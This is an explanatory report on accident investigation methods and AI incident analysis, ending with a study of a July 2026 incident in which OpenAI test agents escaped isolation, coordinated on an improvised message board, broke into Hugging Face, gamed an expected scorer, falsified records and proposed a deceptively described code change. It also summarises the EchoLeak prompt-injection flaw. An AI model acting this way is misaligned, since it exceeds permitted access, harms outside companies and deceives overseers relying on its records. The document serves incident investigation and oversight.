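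Some critics reply that such explanations can excuse real negligence. Almost any careless act has a background of pressure, poor supervision or bad design. If that background excuses the operator, it should also excuse her managers, who had deadlines and superiors of their own, and then nobody is responsible. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in 2009 that "no blame" should have limits. They thought that once a hospital has trained its staff and made it easy for them to clean their hands, it should penalise those who repeatedly fail to do so.

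Identifying a cause of someone's negligence does not automatically excuse it. The Tempe operator had training, knew the rule against phones and could have obeyed it, so Uber's weak oversight does not remove her responsibility. The same standard applies to Uber's managers, because the company rarely checked the recordings it had and knew that other operators had broken the rule. Investigators should separately ask what would prevent the next accident, because a finding that someone was careless does not answer that question and can tempt them to stop looking.

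### Whom do managers blame when AI goes wrong?

Companies that use AI agents disagree about who should answer for the agents' errors. In a 2026 survey, researchers at the Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when AI makes a serious mistake. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that about a quarter named the employee using the system, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% blamed the supplier, and about as many were unsure.

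This disagreement may be reasonable, because the right answer depends on the case. The article describes a retailer whose employee used AI to automate customer emails. Because of an error in its instructions, the system emailed over 18,000 customers in less than six hours about refunds and cancellations that were not real. The employee may have written the faulty instructions, but an investigator would also ask who approved the system without a limit on how many emails it could send. The survey recorded opinions about responsibility, so it cannot show who usually causes such errors.

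Experiments suggest that people's judgements also depend on how a company presents the AI. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes research in which people assigned more responsibility to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another human, even when judging themselves. Another paper it describes found that people blamed humans more for an AI's mistakes if the system had a manual mode. Both results fit Elish's account.

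Blame can also shift from people to machines. Fortune (2026) reports on a study by the consulting firm BCG in which more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals reviewed the same document, which contained several errors. The researchers told each of them that it came from a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee". Those who thought it came from an AI employee found fewer errors and were more likely to blame the AI instead of themselves. A company that gives its software a name and a job title may therefore get less careful checking as well as less accountability.

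Neither line of research shows whether people assign blame accurately. Researchers could test this by giving managers the retailer's full case and varying who had the power to stop the emails. If managers still blamed the employee when only the risk team could have stopped the emails, the employee would be in a moral crumple zone.

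## Does each kind of failure need its own diagnostic method?

The main argument for using one method for every kind of failure is that nobody knows which kind has occurred when an inquiry begins. The Post Office treated missing money as a problem with subpostmasters, so its investigators had little reason to examine the software. An inquiry that covers people, machines and organisations from the start is less likely to make this mistake. A common method also makes accidents easier to compare.

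The argument for separate methods is that a general method helps an investigator decide where to look but not choose between rival causes. For example, a missed warning and a label that was trusted too much can leave almost identical records, and investigators may need an experiment to tell them apart.

### Methods for the whole accident

*What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) covers four widely used methods, including HFACS, AcciMap and CAST.

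Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for aviation. It turns Reason's Swiss cheese model into a checklist of 19 categories on four levels. The levels run from unsafe acts, such as a slip, up to organisational influences, such as budget cuts. An analyst assigns a category to each factor that contributed to an accident. Because the categories are fixed, an airline can count how often each one appears across hundreds of accidents.

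Jens Rasmussen introduced the AcciMap, a diagram for analysing accidents, in 1997. The analyst writes each decision, action and condition in a box and places it on one of six levels, from national government down to equipment and surroundings. Arrows run from each box to the boxes it influenced. Because the method has no fixed list of causes, the analyst can include a factor that nobody anticipated, but diagrams of different accidents are hard to compare.

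CAST, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control. People, software and organisations at several levels are supposed to enforce safety constraints, such as a ban on taking off from the wrong runway. For each controller, the investigator asks what it was responsible for, what it did, what assumptions it acted on and what circumstances made the action seem right.

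MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies these questions to Comair Flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short, but nothing on the aircraft had failed. The crew believed they were on the right runway, and its missing lights did not surprise them because they thought lights were out across the airport. Their chart did not show that construction had changed the taxi route. The airport had faxed Comair a notice about the change, but Comair's procedures left it out of the crew's flight papers. One tired controller was handling both the tower and the radar. An inquiry that stopped at the pilots' error would have left the chart, the handling of notices and the staffing unchanged.

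### A payment to a fraudster

An invented case shows in more detail how CAST works. A building company uses an AI tool to check invoices. A fraudster posing as its regular timber supplier sends an invoice for £48,000 with new bank details, and the tool gives it a green "low risk" label. A small amber mark on the same screen shows that the account number has changed. Company rules require clerks to phone the supplier before paying into a changed account. The clerk approves the payment after 11 seconds without phoning. Three weeks later, the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

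Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, summarise CAST in nine steps. The investigator first names the hazard, which here is that money goes to an account the supplier does not own. The second step is to state the constraint that should have prevented it: nobody pays into a changed account until someone has confirmed the change by phone.

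The third step is to draw the control structure. The tool labels the invoice and the clerk approves it. The payments manager supervises the clerks, and a software company trains the tool. The drawing also includes feedback. Clerks can report wrong labels to the manager, but the software company learns only which invoices clerks held back and later released.

The investigator then lists the events that led to the loss and examines the transfer itself. Nothing broke, because the bank sent the money where the clerk told it to. The sixth step, which examines the higher levels of control, takes the most work:

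| Controller | Responsibility | Action | Why it seemed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | Flag possible fraud | Labelled the invoice low risk | The supplier's name, the amount and the date fitted earlier invoices |
| Clerk | Phone the supplier about a changed account | Approved the payment without phoning | She says she thought the green label covered the account number |
| Payments manager | Make sure clerks phone | Set a target of 90 invoices a day and did not check the phone log | The company had lost nothing to fraud in two years |
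| Software company | Train the tool to catch fraud | Rewarded it for reducing the number of invoices that clerks held and later released | Customers had complained about needless delays |

The seventh step concerns communication. The manager assumed that the tool compared account numbers, while the software company assumed that clerks phoned about every change, so each relied on a check that the other was not making. The investigator also finds that another clerk had emailed the manager four months earlier to warn that the tool had passed an invoice with a changed account.

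In the eighth step, the investigator looks at how the system changed over time. Clerks phoned about nearly every changed account when the tool was new, but two years later, with twice as many invoices, they phoned about one in five. In the last step, the investigator makes recommendations. The company could block any payment to a changed account until a clerk has recorded a call, and it could tell the software company about confirmed frauds as well as needless delays.

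This analysis is useful, but parts of the table are still guesses. The clerk gave her explanation after she knew about the fraud, and she may never have noticed the amber mark. The tool may have mislabelled the invoice because of how its developers rewarded it, or because it never received the supplier's old account number. CAST's nine steps don't include an experiment that would settle these questions.

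HFACS has the same gap, because the analyst has to know why the clerk gave her approval before choosing a category. The approval would be a perceptual error if she misread the screen, a decision error if she trusted the label, and a routine violation if clerks had generally stopped following the phone rule.

### Do different methods give different answers?

The choice of method may affect an investigation's conclusions. *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, 2012) compared three methods on a disaster in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge, where six students and their teacher drowned on a guided gorge walk. Separate analysts independently applied AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP, the theory of accidents on which CAST is based. Their results differed significantly, though some of the differences may have come from the analysts rather than the methods. The paper recommended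 a modified AcciMap with a list of failure modes for the field in question, which would combine the diagram with something like HFACS's categories.

Underwood and Waterson studied the derailment of an express train at Grayrigg in Cumbria in February 2007, which killed one passenger. The train derailed at a set of points, the movable rails that divert trains from one track to another, after the bars holding those rails in position failed. A local manager had volunteered to inspect the points five days earlier but forgot, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete. He had decided to combine two inspections into one, partly because track access was restricted and there was a shortage of staff.

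The researchers applied AcciMap, CAST and an Australian method based on the Swiss cheese model to the official report. All three methods led them beyond the missed inspection to how Network Rail, which managed the track, organised maintenance. AcciMap and the Australian method each summarised the accident in one diagram. CAST took about twice as long and produced several documents, but it showed more clearly who controlled what and where feedback was missing.

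This study cannot show how often independent analysts would agree, because Waterson did the AcciMap analysis, Underwood did the other two, and they then discussed any disagreements until they agreed. They rated AcciMap's reliability as low and the other methods' as moderate, but acknowledged that these ratings were subjective.

The official report also limited what any method could add, because no method can recover evidence that the original investigators did not collect. The government level of the AcciMap stayed empty because the report contained no information about that level. The researchers could not tell from the CAST analysis whether years of reorganisation at Network Rail had made an accident more likely.

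An investigator's method may in turn affect what evidence they collect. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. They argued that each manual is based on a model of how accidents happen, and that investigators who follow it tend to find the causes included in that model. In the payment case, an investigator whose manual treats accidents as human error would request the clerk's training record but probably not the tool's. The study examined only the manuals, so it does not show how often real investigations missed a cause for this reason.

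### Do analysts agree with one another?

Even analysts who use the same method may disagree. The percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading, because people who choose categories at random will sometimes agree too. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts each classify 70% of the factors in a set of accidents as slips and 30% as poor decisions. They would agree on 58% of the factors by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they actually agree on 79%, kappa is only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

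The evidence on HFACS's reliability is mixed. Olsen and Shorrock (2010), in *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system*, tested the Australian military's version at an air traffic control unit and found low agreement between participants, even on the broader categories. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) found HFACS reliable in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*. Their team included the two people who created HFACS, but a difference in the task may matter more. Their participants classified causal factors that someone had already extracted from accident reports, while Olsen and Shorrock's worked from incident reports. Agreement is probably easier when the factors have already been identified, which real investigators have to do themselves.

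*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, compared AcciMap, CAST and a newer method, AcciNet. It found no meaningful difference in how consistently analysts repeated their own analyses, though consistency does not show that an analysis is correct.

The correctness of a method's findings is harder to test. Researchers have often compared methods on a single accident, such as the Tempe crash in Stanton, Salmon and colleagues' *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, but they can't fully check the results because nobody knows all of the accident's true causes. Hulme and colleagues note that few studies had formally examined the reliability or validity of these methods. They tested validity themselves in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* and concluded that the methods need more research before people can use them with confidence.

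### Testing each cause separately

The remaining questions about the payment call for diagnostic probes, and each suspected cause needs a different one.

To find out whether the clerk relied too much on the label, the investigator can remove it. Suppose the company adds 200 test invoices with changed account numbers to the ordinary work of comparable clerks over several months, and arranges that approving one sends no money. Half of them, chosen at random, have the green label and the rest have no label. The results might be:

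| | Clerk phones the supplier | Clerk approves without phoning |
|---|---|---|
| Green label | 30 | 70 |
| No label | 80 | 20 |

Clerks fail to phone about 20 of every 100 changed accounts without the label, and the label adds another 50. If the label never prompts a call that a clerk would otherwise have skipped, and the clerk in the original case was typical, there is about a 71% chance (50 ÷ 70) that she would have phoned without the label.

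If clerks instead approved 65 invoices without the label and 70 with it, over-reliance would explain very little. The investigator might then enlarge the amber mark to see whether clerks had been missing it. The test should also count needless calls about unchanged accounts, to separate a change in how well clerks tell changed accounts from unchanged ones (sensitivity) from a change in how readily they call (response criterion).

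The same experiment turns the substitution test into a measurement, because the people who saw the green label are substitutes for the clerk. They did what she did 70% of the time, so replacing her would leave the company with about the same risk. If they had done so only 5% of the time, the investigator would have to ask what was different about her training, her eyesight or her circumstances that day.

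None of this explains why the tool gave the wrong label. Engineers could first put the supplier's old account number back on the fraudulent invoice and run the tool again. If the risk score does not change, the tool either does not receive the account number or does not use it. If it does not receive the number, changing the training reward would not help.

If the tool does receive the number, the developers can test whether the incentive caused the error. They would train several new copies on the same data with the original reward for reducing needless delays, and several with a reward for catching confirmed frauds. They need several of each because training is partly random. If only the copies with the new reward flag the invoice, the original reward probably caused the error. If the tool is built on a language model, telling it to be more careful would be a weaker test, since its behaviour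 may still reflect the reward it was trained on. Outside investigators doing model forensics often have to rely on such changes in wording because they cannot retrain the model.

To find out whether managers failed to act on a warning, the investigator has to trace it upwards. Suppose the other clerk wrote that the tool had passed a changed account and that she caught it only because she knew the supplier. Suppose the manager then forwarded this to the software company as "please show account changes more clearly", and the company added it to a list of possible features. The manager's version left out that the tool had passed a possible fraud. Sending clerks' reports to the software company unedited might have helped.

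Tracing a warning shows what happened to it, but not what would have happened if the manager had forwarded the original email. To find that out, the investigator would have to rerun the company's decision, but managers who have just lost £48,000 will take a similar warning seriously, even if they would have ignored it before. The company also made the original decision over four months, under pressure from a daily target and a contract with the software company, which an afternoon's exercise cannot recreate.

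Comparing offices is sometimes a reasonable substitute. If the company's other offices use the same tool, the investigator can check whether clerks phone more often where the daily target is lower. If they do, the target is a plausible cause, although those offices may also have more experienced clerks or fewer suppliers.

In the payment case, CAST led the investigator to the manager's target and the software company's missing feedback, which an experiment on clerks would not have revealed. Experiments could then test explanations that the investigator had to accept untested when using CAST. Each kind of failure therefore needs its own test, but an investigator who starts with one of those tests has already assumed which kind of failure occurred.

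The tests are also expensive and not always necessary. Blocking payments to changed accounts would work whether the clerk missed the amber mark or trusted the green label, so the company can do it without waiting for an experiment. The experiment is worth the cost if the company is choosing between remedies that each address only one cause, such as a larger mark and a less reassuring label.

### Frameworks for AI incidents

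Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) try to combine a general method with the evidence needed to test each cause. Their paper, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divides the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training data, the developer's standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools (the scaffolding). Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as a vague request or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The researchers stress that calling these errors cognitive does not imply a human-like mind.

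They then link each group to the records an investigator would need:

| Group | Most useful records |
|---|---|
| System factors | Standing instructions, scaffolding logs, system documentation and a history of changes |
| Contextual factors | The user's request, outside material the agent read, and details of its tools, such as access requirements and errors |
| Cognitive errors | The reasoning trace, and the agent's responses and actions |

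No record is specific to cognitive errors, because the records listed for them also help diagnose the other two groups. An investigator has to infer a cognitive error from what the agent wrote and did, and a reasoning trace may be incomplete. To test the inference, the investigator may need to rerun the incident with the same model version and settings.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The system factor was that Copilot's scaffolding did not block the instructions or the outgoing data. The contextual factor was the malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read.

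The cognitive error is less certain. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Labelling outside text more clearly might fix the first problem but not the second. Public information was not enough to tell which occurred, and Ezell and colleagues list the logs, reasoning traces and records of Microsoft's changes that investigators would need. The framework was useful for identifying this gap in the evidence, but it did not produce a diagnosis.

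Such records may be kept only briefly or not at all. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to keep nothing. Under a 30-day limit, the building company would have had about nine days to request the records after its supplier complained.

The framework also covers only part of the payment case. An investigator could list the software company's reward as a system factor and a missing account number as a contextual one. But the framework has no category for the clerk who accepted the label or the manager who weakened the warning, so the investigator would still need something like CAST to cover them.

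Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, include more of the surrounding organisation. They adapt failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail, with causes, warning signs and controls for each. Their AI version has four levels:

- faults in technical components, such as a wrong prediction
- faults in the operating loop, such as a skipped check
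- unacceptable conduct by an agent, such as an unauthorised action
- failures of governance or of a network of agents, such as details lost when one agent hands work to another

They also treat unclear escalation paths and automation bias as conditions that affect whether people catch a technical failure. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed, so testing each one separately might find nothing wrong.

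Engineers can do this analysis before any harm occurs. One warning sign on Pan and colleagues' list is an error on a sentinel case, a test case with a known answer that engineers run repeatedly. If the building company had planted an invoice with a changed account every week, it might have discovered that the green label was unreliable before losing any money. But a warning sign does not identify its cause, so a wrong label on a planted invoice would not show whether the reward or missing information was responsible.

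Pan and colleagues also warn against judging reliability from a count of incidents alone. They analysed reports of test cars in California leaving autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported 224 and Zoox 58, but Waymo's cars had driven much further, so Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times higher. The building company would likewise need to know how many changed accounts its tool had processed before deciding whether a fix had worked.

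Neither paper reports a validation of its framework. Ezell and colleagues describe their list of causes as incomplete and the science behind their cognitive category as immature. Pan and colleagues use three case studies (the California cars, an image classifier under attack and simulated errors in a car's perception) to illustrate statistical methods, but do not test the list of failure modes. Pan and colleagues add that most of the recent evidence on how agents fail comes from simulated tasks or faults that researchers built themselves, and needs to be checked against real use before anyone can estimate failure rates from it.

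Either framework would be easier to test directly than methods like CAST, because developers can create AI incidents with known causes. They could build forty versions of the payment case, some with a misleading reward, some with a missing account number and some with an amber mark that is hard to see. Researchers would give several teams the same records, provide the framework to half the teams, and count how often each team identified the planted cause. A manager's failure to act on a warning would be much harder to stage realistically, so the results would apply more to diagnosing software and its users than to diagnosing organisations.

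## What did the investigations of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show, and miss?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results of an outside inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits.

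Together, the two reports explain the agents' behaviour fairly well. They explain much less about why OpenAI's staff did not stop the agents sooner despite several warnings, because only OpenAI examined that question.

### The attack

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a specified software weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off its usual cyber safeguards and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. From 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of them. About 95% of those that joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

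The agents were supposed to have no open internet access and no contact with one another, but by 8 July some had found ways around both limits. About 1,200 of them used an internal software store as a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories before the company shut them out on 13 July.

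### Why did the agents attack?

The agents probably did not misunderstand the rules. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified weakness and a warning that any other method would fail. Wijk and colleagues found many reasoning traces in which an agent described attacking Hugging Face as outside the task. One trace continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

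OpenAI's tests provide separate evidence that impossible tasks mattered. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If that figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). Some of this difference may arise because an agent stops when it solves its task, while an agent with an impossible task keeps running and has longer to find the board. OpenAI could test this by replacing the 198 tasks with solvable ones that take just as long, but its report describes no such run.

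A wrong assumption about scoring also contributed to the attack. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted these flags for full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and their traces show that they assumed a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Much of the agents' later work, including the attack, was an attempt to get past the check they expected. Without that assumption, they might have submitted the flags and not attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI would have had falsely high scores.

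The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. For the outside inquiry, an AI model labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, and most agents seem to have had both motives. The difference matters for prevention because removing the solutions from Hugging Face would not have removed the agents' interest in the scorer.

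Training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which is a clear case of reward hacking. When OpenAI later reviewed reasoning traces from the training runs behind the attack, it found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one of those runs, probing of the surrounding systems had also become more common. The rewards may have taught the behaviour, but models also become more capable during training, and a more capable model may find more ways to cheat. Retraining a copy without those rewards would help separate the two explanations. OpenAI sensibly stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, so that test is ruled out for now.

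OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to use the message board. The research model ran 95% of the agents that attacked, but this share doesn't show that persistence mattered, because neither report gives the number of agents launched on each model. If the research model also ran 95% of all the agents, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol were just as likely to join the attack.

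The agents also influenced one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it, and participation rose quickly after one agent confirmed that a method worked. One agent gave assignments to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and it believes this habit carried over to the improvised board.

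These figures have no comparison group. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators received (full records of agents' reasoning and actions) came from a search for agents that had used the board, so they cannot show how many agents with impossible tasks would have attacked an outside company without reading it. To find out, researchers could restart copies of GPT-5.6 Sol from just before they first read the board, show half of them the real messages and the other half an empty board, and compare what they do.

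A scan of the transcripts found that only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none tried. One agent noted in its trace that there was no user to notify. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated much less when it had the option to stop and call for a human, so it would be worth repeating ExploitGym with a similar option.

### Would production settings have prevented the attack?

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt (standing instructions) and harness (the software around the model). It gives a similar figure for Codex, its coding product, and calls the experiments preliminary.

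This comparison changes the prompt and the harness together, so it cannot show which one caused the fall. OpenAI would also need to test the production prompt with the research harness, and the research prompt with the production harness. If the prompt accounts for most of the fall, the model responds well to instructions to stay within bounds. That would be surprising, because METR found that asking a model not to cheat had little effect. If the harness accounts for most of it, the model may just have had fewer opportunities to go out of bounds, and might behave as before if it found one.

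OpenAI's report also leaves out the original rate, the number of runs and the model tested, all of which matter for such a large claim. If models compromised infrastructure in 20% of runs under research settings, a 100-fold fall would bring the rate to 0.2%. Seeing no compromises in 300 production runs would only make rates above about 1% unlikely, which would support a 20-fold fall. Supporting the 100-fold figure with the same confidence would take about 1,500 runs without a compromise.

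Even a real 100-fold fall in the share of agents that attacked might not have protected Hugging Face. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 2.3% of them, and a rate 100 times lower would still produce seven. A few could have been enough, because one agent found the credentials and another was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. But with less help and encouragement from other agents, fewer than seven might have attacked.

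OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions, on records from the attack. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI doesn't report how often the system flagged harmless actions in this test, and a reviewer that flagged every action would have caught all the dangerous ones.

These results apply mainly to OpenAI's customers, who use its models with such protections in place. The attack happened in a research environment where OpenAI had deliberately left them off. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of reasoning traces would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff had received earlier alerts about the agents, and the evaluations had continued.

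### What did OpenAI's staff know?

The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who objected to describing the attack as the work of a rogue AI. He argued that people had chosen to switch off the safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions. The later reports contradict him about the instructions, which ruled out the agents' methods. But he was right that people made the decisions that left the agents free to act, and some of those people had seen warnings:

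| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI's report does not describe a response |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders found agents in an ExploitGym run using a message board and reaching into the internal network | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
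| 5 July | After the software store crashed under the agents' activity, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
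| 19 July | An alert revealed unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Responders investigated and soon began shutting down ExploitGym |
| 20 July | The agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected the incidents |

The May and June warnings show that inattention does not fully explain what happened. OpenAI's timeline shows that people noticed parts of the attack. The responders on 27 June noticed the signal and traced it to the right evaluation. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents hacked through systems for two months "without anyone realizing what the agents were doing", which may be true of the attack as a whole.

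It is harder to tell whether the staff judged it badly. Agents in a hacking test are likely to scan networks, so an alert about scanning is weak evidence that anything is wrong. The message board was stronger evidence, because the agents should have been isolated. The staff may have trusted the isolation to hold, regarded the board as a nuisance, or doubted that they had the authority to halt a research run. Any of these would lead to the same advice. OpenAI now plans to clarify who can pause such work, which suggests that authority was unclear, but a company might add that rule after an accident whatever the cause.

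Information about the board also seems to have got lost. Responders knew about it on 27 June, but OpenAI states that on 5 and 6 July neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Either the June finding never reached them, or it reached them in a form that did not stand out. Emails and incident tickets might show which happened, as the surviving briefings did for *Challenger*.

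In early July, staff treated the problem as a software fault. They removed a shared credential, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told the software's maker about the flaw. These steps did not address the impossible tasks or the agents' habit of looking for a way out. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different weakness. Resuming the evaluations was understandable if leaders believed they had fixed an ordinary flaw, but it would be much harder to defend if they knew that agents had been working together to exploit that flaw.

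Repeated alerts with no visible harm may have made such behaviour seem routine, which would be normalisation of deviance. An investigator would need more than a few dated warnings to show this, including the number of alerts that earlier evaluations had set off and evidence that staff had become less willing to stop a run.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents shut them down, but do not know what. If it was an automatic process, OpenAI's staff may have known nothing about the attack until 19 July or later, but if a person stopped the runs, someone may have noticed a problem a week earlier.

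Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. This does not show that the staff were unreasonable at the time, because hindsight bias can make warning signs seem more obvious than they were. A fairer test would be to show experienced responders elsewhere the 27 June alert, unmarked among others, and see whether they escalate it. Investigators would also need to interview the on-call staff and find out who could stop an evaluation and how often anyone had done so. OpenAI is still reviewing its response process, so some of this may yet become public.

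### The outside inquiry

Under an agreement reached on 29 July, Wijk and colleagues investigated seven questions: the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs, as well as how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR had wanted a broader scope. The Decoder reports that it had argued such investigations should examine the motives behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

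The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. By the end of the first two days, they had about 285 transcripts. On the second visit, they traced messages back to the agents that wrote them and realised that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at about 30%. It then supplied a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators took 100 random messages and could match 99 to an agent in the new set. Given the sample size, the true share is unlikely to be much below 95%.

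The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified some of the records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the record of an agent's action or its result did not match what had happened. The cases they found were small tests, and the agents' traces suggest that the falsifications were meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigators found no larger falsifications, although a successful one would be hard to detect. Investigators of the Tempe crash did not have this problem, because nothing would have led the car's software to alter its own log. An inquiry into capable agents needs a copy of the records that the agents cannot change.

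Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages, with errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem with the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous".

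This weakness has little effect on the message counts, which come largely from searches for fixed patterns of text. It matters more for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because a model that takes agents' statements at face value would report few deceptions even if there were many. The investigators could have measured this by mixing transcripts with known deceptions into the real ones and counting how many GPT-5.6 Sol caught.

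### Was the inquiry independent?

Readers criticised the inquiry in comments on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One objected that the team was too small and its scope too narrow, that it could not run the model behind most of the attack, and that it had used one of the models involved as its analyst. This reader argued that the method would have failed badly if the models had been scheming together. Another pointed out that OpenAI could remove material from the report and could decline to invite the investigators again. That reader concluded that the report should not be called independent, and wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom like the NTSB's.

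Wijk and colleagues answer some of these points in their report. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. OpenAI shared the transcripts without redaction, answered questions and twice invited them back when the data proved incomplete. They could not have examined so much material in six days without AI. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the research model either. They admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

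The report disagrees with OpenAI about the agents' main motive and describes at length how hundreds of agents knowingly broke the rules, so the critics go too far if they mean that it merely repeats OpenAI's view. The choice of questions is a more serious problem. OpenAI's own decisions were part of what needed explaining, but OpenAI agreed to an inquiry that did not examine them. Even perfect answers to the seven questions would not explain the advice given on 27 June. The NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash, by contrast, also covered the company's management.

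### Would reporting rules help?

Existing law did not require a fuller inquiry. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told The Indian Express that he could not be sure the attack was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents is voluntary.

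GovAI recommends that governments:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
- require more reliable ways to identify whose agent was responsible
- specify which data developers must preserve
- test "safe harbour" arrangements that encourage early and candid reports
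- require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure that lessons reach the rest of the industry

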